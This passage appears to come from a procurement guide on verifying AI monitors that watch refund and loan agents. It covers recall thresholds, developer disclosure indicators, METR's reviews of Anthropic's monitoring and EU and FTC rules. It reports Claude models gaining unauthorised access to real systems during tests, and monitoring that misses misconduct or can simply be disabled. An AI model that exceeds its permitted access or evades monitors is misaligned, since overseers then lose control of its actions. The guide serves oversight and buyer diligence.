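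Two thresholds work better. Under the retest rule described earlier, the retailer needed 144 catches to be confident that recall was above 65%. With 116 or fewer, the whole confidence interval would be below 65%, and the retailer could cancel and get its money back. A count from 117 to 143 would leave the question open, so the retailer would suspend its reliance on the monitor and run more cases.

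A monitor whose true recall was still 75% would catch fewer than 144 cases in about one retest in seven, so calling that a breach would be harsh. It would almost never catch as few as 116. A monitor whose true recall was exactly 65% would catch 116 or fewer in about 2% of retests. These figures assume independent cases.

### What to request from the developer

Some of the evidence can come only from the company that trained the model. Davies and Bearman selected five indicators from 21 candidates and want developers to report them regularly, for example each quarter or with each model release. A buyer can ask for these indicators for the exact model it plans to use.

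| Indicator | What to request | What developers disclose now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside access | Which independent bodies have read raw traces and checked details of the architecture, and on what terms | Some sharing under agreed terms |
| Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, for several types of task | All three report on legibility, but only Google DeepMind uses this measure |
| Faithfulness | Scores on tests for each way a trace can mislead, before and after the later stages of training | No developer reports a full set of tests |
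| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use | All three report results, but no common benchmark exists |
| Uplift | Results for monitors that read only actions, only traces, and both | All three report it, with different tasks and metrics |

Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They rated all three "partial" on the first four indicators and "full" on uplift. They consider the full set feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That reading is slightly generous, since none of the three has fully reported the first four.

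The indicators are deliberately not tied to particular tests, partly to make them harder to game. But this lets a developer choose a test on which its model does well, and a buyer can't compare the result with other developers' results.

The retailer should also request the false-positive rate, which the detection indicator doesn't include, and ask whether the monitor reads all the relevant traffic, a question Davies and Bearman leave out of their scope. It also needs scores on the summaries it will receive, as well as on raw traces.

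An ordinary retailer probably won't get the raw traces. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developer. But the retailer can ask whether any of these parties has checked the developer's figures.

### Why outside verification matters

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much a public report can leave out. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling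 out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The three reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a sensible reason, but a buyer who reads only the public version still gets too favourable a picture of the monitoring.

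The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during its publication review.

Six METR staff now have nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

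METR could disclose this because it had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A buyer that hires an outside tester should insist that the tester have the same right. Otherwise, the buyer can't distinguish a complete report from one with the worst results removed.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose a company's own mistakes. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts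 and found no others of similar or worse severity.

METR's reviews concern the risks that developers' most capable models pose, so the retailer can't use them to judge how well a product detects false reason codes. An independent test of this would have to use the retailer's own cases.

### US law on performance claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose advertising is false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is a close parallel for monitoring products. Workado advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found it was 53% accurate. The FTC also alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have used a wider range of material. A vendor that measured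 its monitor on coding agents and advertised the figure to retailers would risk a similar complaint.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order, and file compliance reports. Workado didn't formally acknowledge wrongdoing, CyberScoop reports.

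The FTC brought two related actions in late 2024. It alleged that Evolv Technologies had exaggerated how well its AI security scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. It also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims about its facial recognition software's accuracy and freedom from racial and gender bias. Evolv's customers were organisations, so this kind of enforcement isn't limited to products for individuals.

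These orders bind only the companies they name, and none sets a minimum accuracy for other products. The standard of evidence was still developing when Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) appeared. The law firm expected the standard to include information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

The Workado order concerns claims a company chooses to make. It doesn't require AI vendors in general to release reasoning traces, show that traces are faithful, or publish recall figures. A retailer that wants those things has to require them in its contract.

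### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The lender's loan agent would probably count as high-risk, while the retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't.

| Provision | Main duty | What it does not require of traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13, transparency | The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions covering its accuracy and limitations | Releasing the reasoning trace |
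| Article 14, human oversight | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Having overseers read traces |
| Article 26, deployers | The lender must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Obtaining raw traces from the model's developer |
| Article 86, explanation | When a decision seriously affects an applicant, the lender must on request explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Giving the applicant the trace, or proving that the trace is faithful |

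A trace could help the lender write an Article 86 explanation, provided the lender checks the stated reason before it sends the letter.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these provisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covered Articles 13, 14 and 26, while Article 86 is in a separate chapter. The lender should check the current consolidated text for each article before writing any date into a contract.

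Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty can cover a refund agent that talks to customers. The 2024 text set its start date as 2 August 2026. The duty doesn't entitle customers to learn why the agent refused a refund.

### Draft terms

The terms below are a starting point for the retailer's lawyers. Schedule A contains the bounded promise. Schedule B lists everything the test result depends on: the agent's model, settings, instructions and tools, and the monitor's version and threshold.

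1. Claims. The vendor promises the performance in Schedule A. If its advertising or dashboard makes a broader claim, Schedule A applies.
2. Testing. The retailer may test the monitor before acceptance, after any change to Schedule B, and once a quarter. It may keep its test cases secret until it has the results. It may hire an independent tester, who may disclose whether either company withheld evidence and whether the conclusions depend on it.
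3. Changes. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the monitor. It passes on news of changes to the agent's model or reasoning summaries within two working days of learning about them. The promise in Schedule A lapses when a change takes effect and resumes when the monitor passes a retest.
4. Traces. If the retailer has access to raw traces, the vendor stores them unaltered with the model version and time. It labels every passage on the dashboard as a raw trace, a summary or a progress update. It doesn't use traces or alerts to train any model without the retailer's written consent.
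5. Incidents. The vendor notifies the retailer within 24 hours of learning that the monitor stopped, skipped runs or failed to detect a type of misconduct covered by Schedule A. It identifies the affected runs, scans them again, and corrects its report if it later finds more.
6. Remedies. An inconclusive retest pauses the retailer's payments until the companies have run more cases. A clear failure lets the retailer cancel and recover the fees it has paid since the last successful test.

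The last part of the incident term matters because a first search may miss something, as Anthropic's did. The retailer also needs quick notice so it can hold late "faulty" refunds for staff approval while the monitor is down.

### What a vendor could reasonably refuse

The vendor doesn't control the agent's model and may learn about an update no earlier than the retailer does, so the draft only requires the vendor to pass on news it already has. The retailer has its own account with the developer and should watch for announcements too.

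Secret test cases may seem unfair to a vendor that can't check how the retailer labelled them. After each test, the retailer could show the vendor any disputed cases and let an independent expert decide whether the labels are correct. The retailer would then have to replace those cases before the next test.

Cost is a harder objection. The retailer in this example needs 200 known cases of misconduct and 10,000 proper refunds, and a vendor with hundreds of small customers can't afford a trial like that for each of them. Small buyers with similar agents could share a test set. It would fit each company less well, so the vendor should charge less for the promise or set a lower pass mark.

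A vendor may also worry that describing what its monitor misses will help attackers. It can give the retailer the details in confidence, as long as the retailer may still show them to its auditors and regulators. If a failure was discovered at another customer, the vendor can describe the type of failure without naming that customer.

The vendor's sales staff will probably have the strongest complaint, because "Flags 75% of one kind of false refund" looks weak beside a competitor's promise to reveal why an agent made a decision, even if the competitor has measured nothing. The retailer can remove this disadvantage by requiring every bidder to fill in the same Schedule A and run its monitor on the same held-out cases.
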